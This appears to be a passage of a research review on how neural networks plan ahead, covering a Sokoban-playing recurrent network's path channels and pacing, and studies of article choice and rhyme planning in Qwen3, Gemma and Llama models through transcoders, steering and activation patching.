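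Here *h* is the hidden state and *p* is the probe's vector for that direction. The box moved as intended in 49% of cases. Many failures involved pushes that would have made the level unsolvable, which the network seemed to avoid. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and required only one to work without an obvious deadlock. Once they stopped intervening, the network often switched from the imposed plan to a better one.

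### Walking in circles to gain time

The plan is poor at first. Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps and found that their probes became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra internal passes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan also grew longer. The network solved some levels only when it had extra time. Without that time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels.

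The network also sometimes gains time to plan by walking the player in a loop, back to the same square, without touching a box. Every step loses 0.1 points, but finishing a level earns 10, so a short delay can be worthwhile if it prevents a push that makes the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and counted 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps.

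During loops, the plan's F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at matched times in other levels. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because plans at the start of a loop were much worse (51% against 68%) and so had more room to improve. The interventions are more convincing. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, the player then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% of levels, so the time a loop took evidently mattered more than the walking itself.

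The researchers also retrained the network with a "do nothing" move that carried a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller the penalty, the more often the network stood still instead of looping, while the total number of wasted steps stayed about the same. The network could do this without representing that it is stalling. A probe for whether it was in a loop did poorly, so the player may just wander until the plan supports some push strongly enough.

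Spreading planning over several moves can also make up for having fewer layers. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared recurrent Sokoban networks with two and four layers and roughly equal computation per move. The four-layer network started with a more complete plan, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves and played almost equally well.

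### Channels that hold pushes and kernels that extend them

Bush and colleagues noticed from examples that routes seemed to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the weights that produce this growth in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

Each layer's hidden state has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found that they could read the plan directly, without a probe. One channel, for example, is active on each square from which a box will be pushed right, and another on each square from which a box will be pushed down. In all, 59 channels record future moves of the boxes or the player, and the researchers call these path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten steps,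 and others cover later steps. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done.

To check the labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from the current board. The solve rate fell by 58%. It fell by 41% when they erased a random 37 of the path channels and by 11% when they erased the 37 other channels, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Directly editing the box channels redirected the network in 86% of cases, only slightly more than the best-case figure for the earlier probe.

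The plan grows through kernels, small grids of weights that determine how a channel at one square affects channels at neighbouring squares. Let *R* and *D* be the "push right" and "push down" channels, with *x* counting columns from the left and *y* counting rows from the top. Leaving out the network's gates and some of the turns, the update for *R* is roughly

*R*′(*x*, *y*) = *R*(*x*, *y*) + *a* *R*(*x*−1, *y*) + *b* *R*(*x*+1, *y*) + *c* *D*(*x*, *y*−1) − *d* *D*(*x*, *y*) − *obstacle*(*x*, *y*)

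The *a* term extends a route forward, since a box pushed right from one square arrives at the next. The *b* term extends it backward from a push already planned. The *c* term lets a route turn a corner, but it is smaller than the straight terms, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them. The *d* term makes different directions compete for the same square, though only in the short-term channels. The last term stops routes at walls and targets.

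### A small board worked by hand

Take nine squares with walls along the bottom and right-hand edges, and open floor above and to the left, where the player can walk.

| 1: box | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5: wall | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9: target |

The box can reach the target by two routes of four pushes each: two down and then two right, or two right and then two down. The table tracks the two channels.

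| Stage | "Push down" active on | "Push right" active on |
|---|---|---|
| First response to the board | 1, 6 | 1, 8 |
| After one extension | 1, 4, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| After the competition | 1, 4 | 7, 8 |

First, the box activates "down" and "right" on its own square. The target activates "down" on 6 and "right" on 8, the two squares from which one push could move the box onto the target. The forward kernels then add "down" on 4 and "right" on 2, while the backward kernels add "down" on 3 and "right" on 7. Both routes are now complete, each built half from the box and half from the target.

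Square 1 can't keep both directions because each suppresses the other, and a small initial advantage grows until only one is left. In a similar level that Taufeeque and colleagues tested, the two directions began almost equal, and the network's weights slightly favoured "down". When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions' channels, both routes stayed active. On this board, once only "down" is left on square 1, the rest of the other route fades.

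If square 3 is a wall, the route to the right stops at square 2, and the wall puts a negative value in the "right" channel at square 3. The backward kernel that would have extended a good route now carries the negative value to square 2 and then to square 1, where it weakens "right" so that the network chooses "down". This is how the network backtracks from a dead end. In a larger level, when the researchers forced the values at such a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

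The player's path follows from the plan for the box. To push the box down from 1, the player must stand above it, so the channels for the player copy the box's route shifted up by one square and add the walk to get there. Other channels then pick out the planned move on the player's current square and pass it to the output.

### How complete the account is

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues suggested, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by comparing several plans, because they had found no sign that it held two plans at once or attached a value to each. The 2025 study revises that conclusion, finding that the path channels can hold rival routes, whose strengths determine which one survives.

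The network normally prefers short routes because they tend to connect first, not because activation strength measures length. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes in its hidden state, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from completion. It chose the longer route, which arrived with the stronger activation. When they left the longer route three squares from completion instead, it chose the shorter one.

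The account also predicts a way to fix the network's failure on boards much larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training, where routes faded before their ends could meet. Multiplying by 1.2 the weights that maintain and extend the routes let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, compared with 15 before. The researchers also found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four other copies of the network, trained from different random starting points.

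Even so, they describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. They can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen route. They left 21 of the 96 channels unlabelled. The mechanism may also depend on an architecture unusually well suited to this game, in which every square has its own hidden state and is linked to its neighbours.

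Planning from both ends is harder to detect than the plan itself. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents the trained network and the research question, but not the paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung had co-written. The agents recovered an average of 8.3 of the paper's 11 main findings. They did well at probing for future moves but missed that the network plans from both ends.

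### What language models have not been shown to do

Claude also works backward from a goal when it uses "rabbit" to choose "like", but this is one step found on one prompt. In the Sokoban network, the same kernel repeats the backward step square after square. Researchers found this kernel in the weights, so the explanation applies to any board. Taufeeque and colleagues draw this contrast, describing the explanations of Claude as local to their prompts. No one has found weights in a language model that build a chain of future words from both ends until the two halves meet.

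Holding alternatives has a partial parallel in language models. Claude had "rabbit" and "habit" active together, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that models' hidden states keep information about correct answers the models don't give. The second result is a statistical association, with no mechanism shown for choosing between the answers. There is even less evidence of backtracking. Jacopin reports that small language models make early commitments that no later layer corrects, even when they are wrong.

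Researchers also haven't shown an equivalent of pacing within a line of verse. GPT-2 multiplied more accurately when given extra zeros, but the researchers supplied them. The Sokoban network creates its own delay by pacing, and its training favored this because one hasty push could make the level unsolvable.

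## How Qwen3 models hold a rhyme in advance without building the line around it

Choosing between "a" and "an" is about the simplest backward planning a language model can do, because the right article depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. Older models did it badly. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* reports that GPT-2 Large made "an" its top prediction about 1,500 times on a sample of text in which the word occurs 12,000 times, perhaps because "a" is the safer guess. One neuron in a late layer strongly promoted "an" before "apple", but the paper only partly explains how the model determined when to use "an".

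Hanna and Ameisen studied the question in Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They compared five models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using transcoders to build attribution graphs like those for Claude. Each transcoder imitated a single feedforward layer, unlike those used for Claude. An earlier version of the study, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, calls its two-part definition of planning "stringent". The researchers tested for forward and backward planning on simple grammatical tasks before testing couplets.

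### From "accountant" to "an"

Each prompt describes a job or an object and stops just before the article, as in "Someone who handles financial records is". A completed example about a biologist comes first, so the model follows the pattern. Of the 458 descriptions, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen report recall for each article separately. Recall for "an", for example, is the share of the 105 "an" descriptions for which the model chose "an".

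All the models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the two smallest models had a recall of zero because they always chose "a". Recall then rose with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.8.

In that model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for accounting are already active on the word "is". They activate features that promote "accountant" or its first few letters, and these in turn activate features that promote the correct article, "an". The accounting features seem to represent the word or concept wherever it appears, not just in planning, much like the "green" feature in Claude.

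To test the graphs, the researchers wrote a rule for finding planning features automatically. A feature counted if it was active on "is" and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. The researchers set these features to zero on prompts where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five on prompts where it had chosen the wrong one.

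Removing the features made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on prompts that needed "a", which makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs to anticipate the noun only when overriding that default. Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often failed the task without it. In those two models, far fewer planning features were active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right, so they failed partly because they didn't activate the noun strongly enough in advance. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

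The accounting features might have this effect more simply, if the vector that each one adds to the hidden state happens to point towards the token "an". If another part of the model promoted both articles, that small push would be enough to pick the right one. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while holding every other feature at its original value, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Removing the planning features then did much less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as the ones that promote "an".

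Hanna and Ameisen also boosted the same planning features in the middle of children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. They take this as further evidence that the noun features don't promote the article directly. It also suggests that this kind of planning depends on the sentence, since the noun influences the article only where the sentence already needs one.

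### Agreement in other sentences

The model might treat "an accountant" as one long word and simply start writing it, so Hanna and Ameisen also used a task in which the model has to choose a verb. If there were five dogs and four left, the sentence should continue "there is 1", and it's hard to believe that the model stores "is 1 dog left" as a single unit. The results were similar. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" correctly, and the planning features again affected the choice.

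The smaller models could subtract but failed to make the verb agree with the answer, writing sentences like "there are 1 dog". When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models often changed the number to match the verb. The larger models evidently give agreement more weight, which sometimes makes their arithmetic wrong.

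Two other tasks gave weaker results. In Spanish, the model had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun such as "pulpo" (octopus). Recall for "la" never exceeded 0.6, few planning features were active, and changing them made little difference. The active features mostly responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word before the noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". In a test of only ten sentences, the researchers replaced one sentence's planning features with another's, and the measure word changed as intended in 20% to 52% of cases, with larger models generally doing better. When they blocked indirect routes, about half of the effect remained, so here the nouns may partly promote their measure words directly.

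Maar and colleagues tested article choice in 23 models, including some with only one billion parameters. They used questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart", and steered at the question mark towards one noun or the other. The article shifted to match the noun in every model. Differences between the tests may explain why the two smallest Qwen3 models, by contrast, always chose "a". A steering vector averaged over many questions may encode a preference for "an" as well as the noun. Shifting how often a model writes each article is also easier than getting it to choose the right one unaided.

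### Fetching the rhyme late

An article has to fit a noun that usually follows immediately, so none of this shows planning over a whole line. To test for that, Hanna and Ameisen used couplets. They had Qwen3-32B write first lines on 43 topics, which gave them 985 lines that the models were unlikely to have memorised. Each model then wrote the second line of each couplet, taking the most likely token at each step.

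The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted, as in "craze" and "page". After a line ending in "take root", it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit". The smallest model continued the same line with "And where the stars are born, they sing", which doesn't rhyme at all.

The researchers then traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. One of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets runs:

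> Fury burns where calm once stayed,  
> Hope flickers where the shadows laid.

At the end of the first line, some features represent the sound of "stayed" and others mark the end of a line of verse. The model shows little sign of using the sound when it starts the second line. Partway through, "near end of line" features, which normally occur two to four tokens before a line break, become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, which the end-of-line features mark, and attention brings the rhyme information forward. The rhyme features then stay active until the model writes "laid".

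The graphs can't show why the model attended to earlier tokens at that moment, so the researchers tested this part of the account by changing features. Using only couplets that the model had originally rhymed, they boosted the "near end of line" features fivefold from the third token of the second line onward. In every model except the smallest, the rhyme came more than two tokens early. Some models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

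Reversing the same features by multiplying them by −5 cut rhyming from 100% to below 20% in all but the smallest model. The text remained fluent, so the intervention hadn't simply broken the models. Reversing the end-of-line features on the first line had a similar effect, which is consistent with attention using them to find the rhyme.

For a more precise test, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the "near end of line" features by −6 and found the five attention heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell the most. They then left the features unchanged and redirected only those heads' attention away from the end of the first line. Rhyming fell well below 100%, but it remained 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they reversed the features. These heads therefore carry some of the rhyme information, but probably not all of it.

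This circuit is close to improvisation, because the model retrieves the rhyme sound a few tokens before using it. Claude, by contrast, chose the ending "rabbit" before starting the line.

### Giving the model a different rhyme

Even so, the rhyme features at the end of the first line might shape the whole second line. To test this, the researchers swapped those features before the model wrote the second line. They multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and added those from a randomly chosen couplet with a different rhyme sound, at seven times their usual strength.

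The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a moderate success given that the 14-billion-parameter model reached only about 60% without interference. Some of the shortfall may come from how the researchers identified rhyme features. Qwen3 often represents a rhyme in pieces, with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. The researchers' rule missed a fair number of these features, which would have kept promoting the old rhyme.

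This result counts as forward planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but it doesn't show that the model chose anything early. A model that looked up the sound of "stayed" at the last moment would respond to the swap in the same way.

The swap did change the words in between. In the two largest models, the steered line departed from the original sooner than a randomly sampled second line normally did. A model that used the sound only to choose the last word would not have changed the earlier words so much. But backward planning requires the new words to suit the new rhyme better than the old ones, and they might not have done so.

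### The licensing test

To check this, Hanna and Ameisen asked whether the steered line "licenses" the new rhyme, meaning that it provides a context in which a word with that sound fits. Suppose a model has completed the gardener couplet with "window pane", and the researchers steer it towards words that rhyme with "night". A model that plans backward might now write "and watched the garden fade into the night". With the last word removed, the original and steered lines would be:

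> and watched the drops run down the window …  
> and watched the garden fade into the …

The researchers gave the model the same first line followed by each unfinished line in turn, and steered it towards the new rhyme both times. They counted how often its next word had that rhyme. In this example, "night" fits easily after the steered line but not after "window". If the model had built its steered lines around the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after them than after the original lines.

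The Qwen3 models produced the rhyme word about equally often after the steered and unsteered versions of the line, so steering had changed the line's words without making them a better lead-in to the rhyme. This counts against backward planning because the changed words were the only evidence that the plan had shaped the line.

The researchers also switched the steering off and counted how often the old rhyme appeared. It appeared nearly 100% of the time after the original line and about 60% after the steered one. The figure near 100% is weak evidence that the original line sets up its rhyme well, because the researchers used only couplets that rhymed and the model always picks the most likely token. Given its own first words again, it should normally repeat the same ending.

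The 60% figure is more informative. In those cases, the researchers pushed the model towards one sound while it wrote most of the line, and as soon as they stopped, it usually ended the line with the other sound. This would be expected if the model gets its rhyme from the first line late in the second, largely regardless of the words written since then.

The test could miss weak backward planning. Many lines of verse end where dozens of nouns would fit, so a line could suit the new rhyme slightly better without a measurable difference. The two largest models did show small differences in the direction expected if the models were planning. Maar and colleagues reach a different answer with a test that hides the first line. Hanna and Ameisen conclude only that there is no strong backward planning in these couplets.

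Part of the reason for this result may be that Qwen3 holds a sound, whereas Claude planned a particular word. The word "rabbit" calls for "like a" because of what a rabbit is. A sound such as "-ayed" carries no information about grammar or meaning, so it gives a model little to build a line around until the model settles on a word.

### Short phrases such as "in the night"

In some couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model represented a particular word shortly before writing it. Its graph for a line ending "in the night" includes a feature that promotes "night" and is active before the model reaches that word. Such features often appeared with rhymes that need a little setup from the words before them, so Hanna and Ameisen tested whether these features also promote those words.

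They collected features that promoted a rhyme word before it was due and boosted them three-, five- or sevenfold while the model continued short fragments of children's stories. These stories don't need to rhyme and give the model little reason to plan, so if it sets up the word, the boosted feature is probably the cause. In one story, a girl named Mia sees a cat and, without steering, starts to follow it. With the "night" feature boosted, she "saw a cat in the night". Boosting a "dream" feature often led to phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream".

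The researchers checked whether each continuation contained the target word, whether it was coherent, and whether the words before the target had changed to suit it. They judged the changes in wording by hand on a sample and used a Claude model to help judge coherence. Larger models were more likely to include the target and to adapt the words before it, but even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three conditions in only about 10% of cases. Too much steering made models write the target where it didn't belong or write only the target.

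Hanna and Ameisen suggest that these features promote common phrases that end in the target word. That would be a limited form of backward planning, since the feature for "night" would cause the model to write "in the" first. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. The story test shows that they can set up a phrase when boosted, but not that they do so at their normal strength in a poem. The researchers call their uncertainty "rather high".

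### Learning to plan one task at a time

The 14-billion-parameter model plans for "accountant" but hardly at all for "laid", so it doesn't seem to have a general ability to plan. Hanna and Ameisen propose that models learn to plan separately for each task. Whether a model plans on a given task would depend on the model's size, how hard and how common the task is, and how much getting it right reduces the training error. Articles are very common in English text, so learning to predict them reduces that error quickly. Couplets are rare, and a model can rhyme fairly well without planning, by looking back at the first line as it nears the end of the second.

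In each successful case, features for a planned word activate other features that adjust the text before it, but those other features have to differ from task to task. Learning to choose "an" before a vowel doesn't help a model build a comparison that ends in "rabbit". This could also explain why forward planning improves at smaller model sizes than backward planning, since representing a coming word may be much the same in every task.

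Some support for this comes from a comparison of Qwen3 models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The untuned models were slightly better at choosing "an", while only the tuned ones became good at choosing "is" in the subtraction problems. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, since articles are typical of ordinary text and instruction tuning heavily emphasizes mathematics. Maar and colleagues likewise found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question.

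None of this tests the hypothesis directly. The researchers didn't measure how often each task occurs in the training data or how much it contributes to the error. The Spanish result fits the idea that planning doesn't transfer between tasks, but Qwen3 may simply be weak in Spanish. A stronger test would train otherwise identical models on different amounts of rhymed verse and check when backward planning appears.

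The study also covers only one family of models. Hanna and Ameisen did this to isolate the effect of size, and they had no transcoders for similarly capable models from other families. They also had none for Qwen3-32B, so they couldn't look for the circuit there. Ma and Rui later used patching, which doesn't need transcoders, on Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They too found that the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line, and that patching at the newline had almost no effect.

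## Where Gemma, Llama and Qwen models hold the coming rhyme

Steering with averaged vectors doesn't need transcoders either, so Maar and colleagues could test 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They counted versions before and after instruction tuning separately, so there were 12 distinct models, 11 of them tested in both versions.

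Jim Maar explains on the project's page at the funding site Manifund that the researchers wanted to measure what Anthropic had shown in detail for only one prompt. The computing cost 600 to 800 dollars. Neel Nanda, who lightly supervised the work and co-wrote the paper, commented on the page that it was nice to see very simple methods reproduce a result found with "very fancy techniques".

### One vector for each change of rhyme

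The researchers chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ight", "-air" and "-oat", and 20 pairs of families to steer between. For each family, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines. They used 85 to build steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. The vector for steering from family A to family B is

*s* = *m* · [ (1/85) Σ *h*(*b*) − (1/85) Σ *h*(*a*) ]

The sums run over the 85 lines *b* from family B and the 85 lines *a* from family A. The vector *h* is the hidden state at one layer and one position, and *m* is 1.5. The researchers added *s* to the hidden state at that position and let the model write the second line without further interference. A multiplier of 1 often worked, but a slightly larger one was more consistent, perhaps because it made up for errors in the vector's direction.

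They tried two positions at every layer, the last word of the first line and the newline after it, and kept the position and layer that worked best. Each model then wrote 50 versions of the second line for each of the 20 test lines, which gave 1,000 couplets for every change of rhyme.

Steering on the last word worked in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without steering. The exceptions were the untuned versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering. The most capable models needed far fewer than the 85 lines, and sometimes a single pair of lines gave a vector that worked.

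The way the models split words into tokens probably doesn't explain the steering results. Most of the rhyming words were single tokens, and the results hardly changed when the researchers kept only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model. Splitting could matter because rhyming words often share their last few letters. If a model split "brick" and "trick" into two tokens each, with the same second token, steering might only swap one token for another.

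### Writing the last word again

The regeneration test checks whether the rest of a line leads towards its rhyme. It hides the couplet's first line and has the model supply the last word of the second line again. In one Gemma 2 9B couplet, the first line is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and the model normally continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it instead writes "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain".

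The test would give the model only "And stood for years, enduring every" or "And stood for years, enduring sun and", with no steering. Few people would guess "trick" after the first fragment, but "rain" is an obvious guess after the second.

Models will sometimes produce a word from the right rhyme family by chance. The researchers estimated how often by counting words from the other nine families, which the line had not been written to reach. All 23 models produced words from the original family more often than this chance rate. After steering, they produced words from the new family about as often as they had from the original one.

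The researchers also compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each word of the second line. In one example, steering Gemma 3 27B from an "-ee" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme changed the most likely word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all", although the two sets of probabilities were still similar. Larger models generally showed such changes at more points in the line, but model size had much less effect on where the first change occurred. As in Qwen3, these changes do not necessarily help the rhyme.

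All the measures were higher in models that rhymed better. This correlation was weaker among couplets that rhymed reliably, and models that responded to the steering earlier in the line didn't necessarily rhyme better. Some produced the rhyming word before the line had reached a natural end.

### Whether instruction tuning makes models plan more

Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than their untuned versions on both rhyming and planning measures. Maar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may improve planning.

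A simpler explanation is that tuned models are better at recognising when a prompt requires a rhyme. An untuned model given the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and one line of verse may not recognise that the next line has to rhyme. In that case its line wouldn't lead towards a rhyme, even if the model were able to plan one. Jacopin found that small untuned models never rhymed on bare prompts, but rhymed up to 78% of the time when earlier lines of the poem set the pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare tuned and untuned models on couplets that both had rhymed.

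The results on questions are also mixed. Some questions had two reasonable answers. For example, the answer to "What large mammal is endangered?" could be an elephant or a whale. Steering towards one answer affected tuned models more on these questions, but there was no clear difference on questions that strongly suggested one answer.

Results for Qwen3 were also mixed. Tuning helped the models choose the right verb in subtraction problems, but it didn't help them choose "an". Hanna and Ameisen found that the untuned models gave the right number in the subtraction problems even after the wrong verb, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. The mixed results give little sign that tuning improves planning in general.

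Tuning also doesn't seem to determine where a model holds the rhyme. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and it worked in both the tuned and untuned versions, so these models must have learned to use the newline during their original training on text.

### The newline in two Gemma models

Steering on the last word worked mainly in the early layers of all the models. In the two Gemma models, steering at the newline also worked in some of the middle layers. It was slightly less effective there, but the second lines scored about as well on the planning measures. Maar and colleagues suspect that some information about the original rhyme bypasses the newline, because later words can attend directly to the unsteered last word.

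A feature in Gemma 2 9B supports this picture. It came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary model that breaks a hidden state into features, much as a transcoder does for a feedforward layer. The feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after a first line with that rhyme. In a sample of 100 couplets, it was consistently inactive on the newline after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B shows no special activity at either newline, and that model can't be steered there.

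To see how Gemma 2 9B uses the information, the researchers steered the newline at layer 27 and looked for points in the second line where the model's preferred next word changed. In the brick couplet, it changed from "every" to "sun" after "enduring". They measured the preference as the difference between the two words' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Steering moved the difference from −2.6, in favour of "every", to 5.48, in favour of "sun".

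They then turned the steering off and changed only two attention heads, head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31. They gave these heads the outputs they had produced under steering. The difference rose to 4.61, so the two heads recovered

(4.61 − (−2.6)) / (5.48 − (−2.6)) = 89%

of the effect. In the other three couplets they recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. In the 66% case, the model still slightly preferred its original continuation. Four chosen examples can't show how often these heads are so important, but two heads are a tiny part of the network.

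Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline. The information they retrieve makes a large difference only at certain points, usually near the end of the line. Feedforward layers 30 to 39 then turn that information into particular words. This resembles the circuit in Qwen3, which also retrieves the rhyme late, but in Gemma 2 9B part of the information comes from the newline.

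The researchers also blocked Gemma 3 27B from attending to one or both of these positions. It could no longer rhyme well when both were blocked, but with either one blocked it still rhymed and did well on the regeneration test. Its best regeneration scores required access to both positions.

When Gemma 3 27B can't attend to the last word, the rhyme has to come from the newline. The model can therefore use rhyme information that it stored there itself, which steering alone could not show. But it doesn't depend on the newline, since it can also get the rhyme from the last word.

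### The handoff in Gemma 3 27B

Ma and Rui studied the same question with probes and activation patching on 14 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used the probes to predict the rhyme word from the hidden state at different positions. If a model just accumulated information as the text went on, the rhyme should be at least as predictable from the first word of the second line as from the newline before it.

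In Gemma 3, the newline probe's advantage over the next-word probe was greater in the largest model than in the smallest. At the layer where the two probes differed most, the newline probe was 11 percentage points more accurate in the 1-billion-parameter model and 38 points more accurate in the 27-billion-parameter model. Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear difference, but the largest model in each family did. The newline therefore seems to gain a special role in holding the rhyme as models grow.

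Patching shows that most of these models don't use the information they hold about the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in words with similar meanings but different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain", so swapping the words hardly changed the subject. For example, they patched hidden states from the "fear" version into the "fright" version and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". One second line that did was "and hoped that someone would appear".

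The table gives the success rates for replacing the hidden states at every layer of one position. Each figure comes from 100 second lines.

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

A probe can detect information about the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but both models still get the rhyme from the last word of the line. Probe results alone would have wrongly suggested that the models use the information at the newline.

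Ma and Rui then replaced one layer at a time. In the early layers of Gemma 3 27B, changing the last word redirects the rhyme, while changing the newline has no effect. Around layer 30, the effect of the last word drops sharply and the effect of the newline rises, reaching 63% at layer 33. They call this a handoff. By then the network has copied the rhyme to the newline, and the second line takes it mainly from there.

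The 63% is an average over only five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates ran from 40% to 90%. The reported 95% confidence interval is 48% to 78%. A larger experiment with steering vectors gave the same pattern. Between layers 30 and 40, steering at the newline succeeded 85% to 95% of the time. Steering Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B again worked only at the last word.

To find which attention heads carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline, Ma and Rui ranked them by how strongly they attended from the newline to that word. Three heads put at least 95% of their attention on it, but replacing their outputs had almost no effect on the rhyme. Replacing the outputs of the top five together produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

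Some of a head's output at the newline comes from other positions, so they used a stricter procedure to isolate the last word's contribution. They ran the original prompt with only the last word's hidden state replaced and recorded each head's output at the newline. They then ran the original prompt again, replacing only the chosen heads' outputs with the recorded ones. With five heads, in layers 28 and 30, the new rhyme appeared in 57% of lines, about 90% of the 63% they had achieved by replacing the newline's whole hidden state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads and the feedforward layers had no effect.

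Adding more heads made the result worse, with 47% for ten and 32% for fifteen. The exact share is uncertain with so few prompts, but the handoff clearly runs through a small part of the network.

It isn't clear why Gemma 3 27B has a handoff when the others don't. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 70B has none and steering at the newline works in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Model family can't be either, since Gemma 3 12B has no handoff. Tokenization also can't fully explain it. Qwen and Llama treat a comma and the line break after it as one token and Gemma treats them as two, but the smaller Gemma 3 models divide text the same way as the 27B model.

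The patching experiments also provide little evidence about backward planning. Every prompt included the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so a plan at the newline couldn't have influenced those words. The researchers scored only the rhyme, not whether the remaining words led up to it.

It is also unclear whether these models plan a particular word, as Claude did with "rabbit", or only a sound. Maar and colleagues steered the models at the newline towards "night" or "light" after a line ending in "tight". This changed the frequency of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They had only a handful of suitable prompts for building the steering vectors, so better vectors might have a larger effect. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

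### A plan, or a different word to look back at

For most open models, then, researchers can change the rhyme only at the last word of the first line. Success is also hardest to interpret at that position, because a model that improvises would attend to the altered word and rhyme with it too.

Maar and colleagues argue that changing one position couldn't predictably alter a later word unless the first position held a planning representation for it. This criterion is too broad, because any earlier word that a model consults would also count as a plan. Ma and Rui interpret the same kind of result differently. They say a model that responds only to changes at the last word is conditioning on that word throughout, and they reserve the term "handoff" for Gemma 3 27B.

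Hanna and Ameisen, by contrast, accept rhyme features on the last word as forward planning. They doubt only that these features make the words in between fit the rhyme.

The case for planning in small models therefore rests mostly on the words leading up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that starts at 1 billion parameters. Even their smallest models did better than chance on the regeneration test, and steering changed the choice of "a" or "an" before a noun in all 23 models. This evidence doesn't depend on where the rhyme is stored. A model that attends to "brick" before every word and uses it to choose words that lead to "trick" is planning backward, even if it never stores a plan anywhere else.

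A small experiment on Gemma 3 27B avoids the problem with the last word. When the model is given "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and an answer that starts "Now there", it normally continues with "are 3". The researchers steered the model at the question mark, which doesn't stand for any number, towards questions whose answer was 1. The model then wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%.

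The researchers also tested whether steering had changed only the verb, which had then changed the number. When they supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the question mark must have carried information about the answer as well as the verb. But this prompt was unusually responsive to steering, which changed the number in fewer than one in ten cases across the whole test set.

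Jacopin objects to how the rhyme study compares models. With the same multiplier for every model, the steering vectors had a length of about 4 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Steering lowered the rhyme rate from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B at a multiplier of 1. The effects were still opposite when the vectors' lengths were closer.

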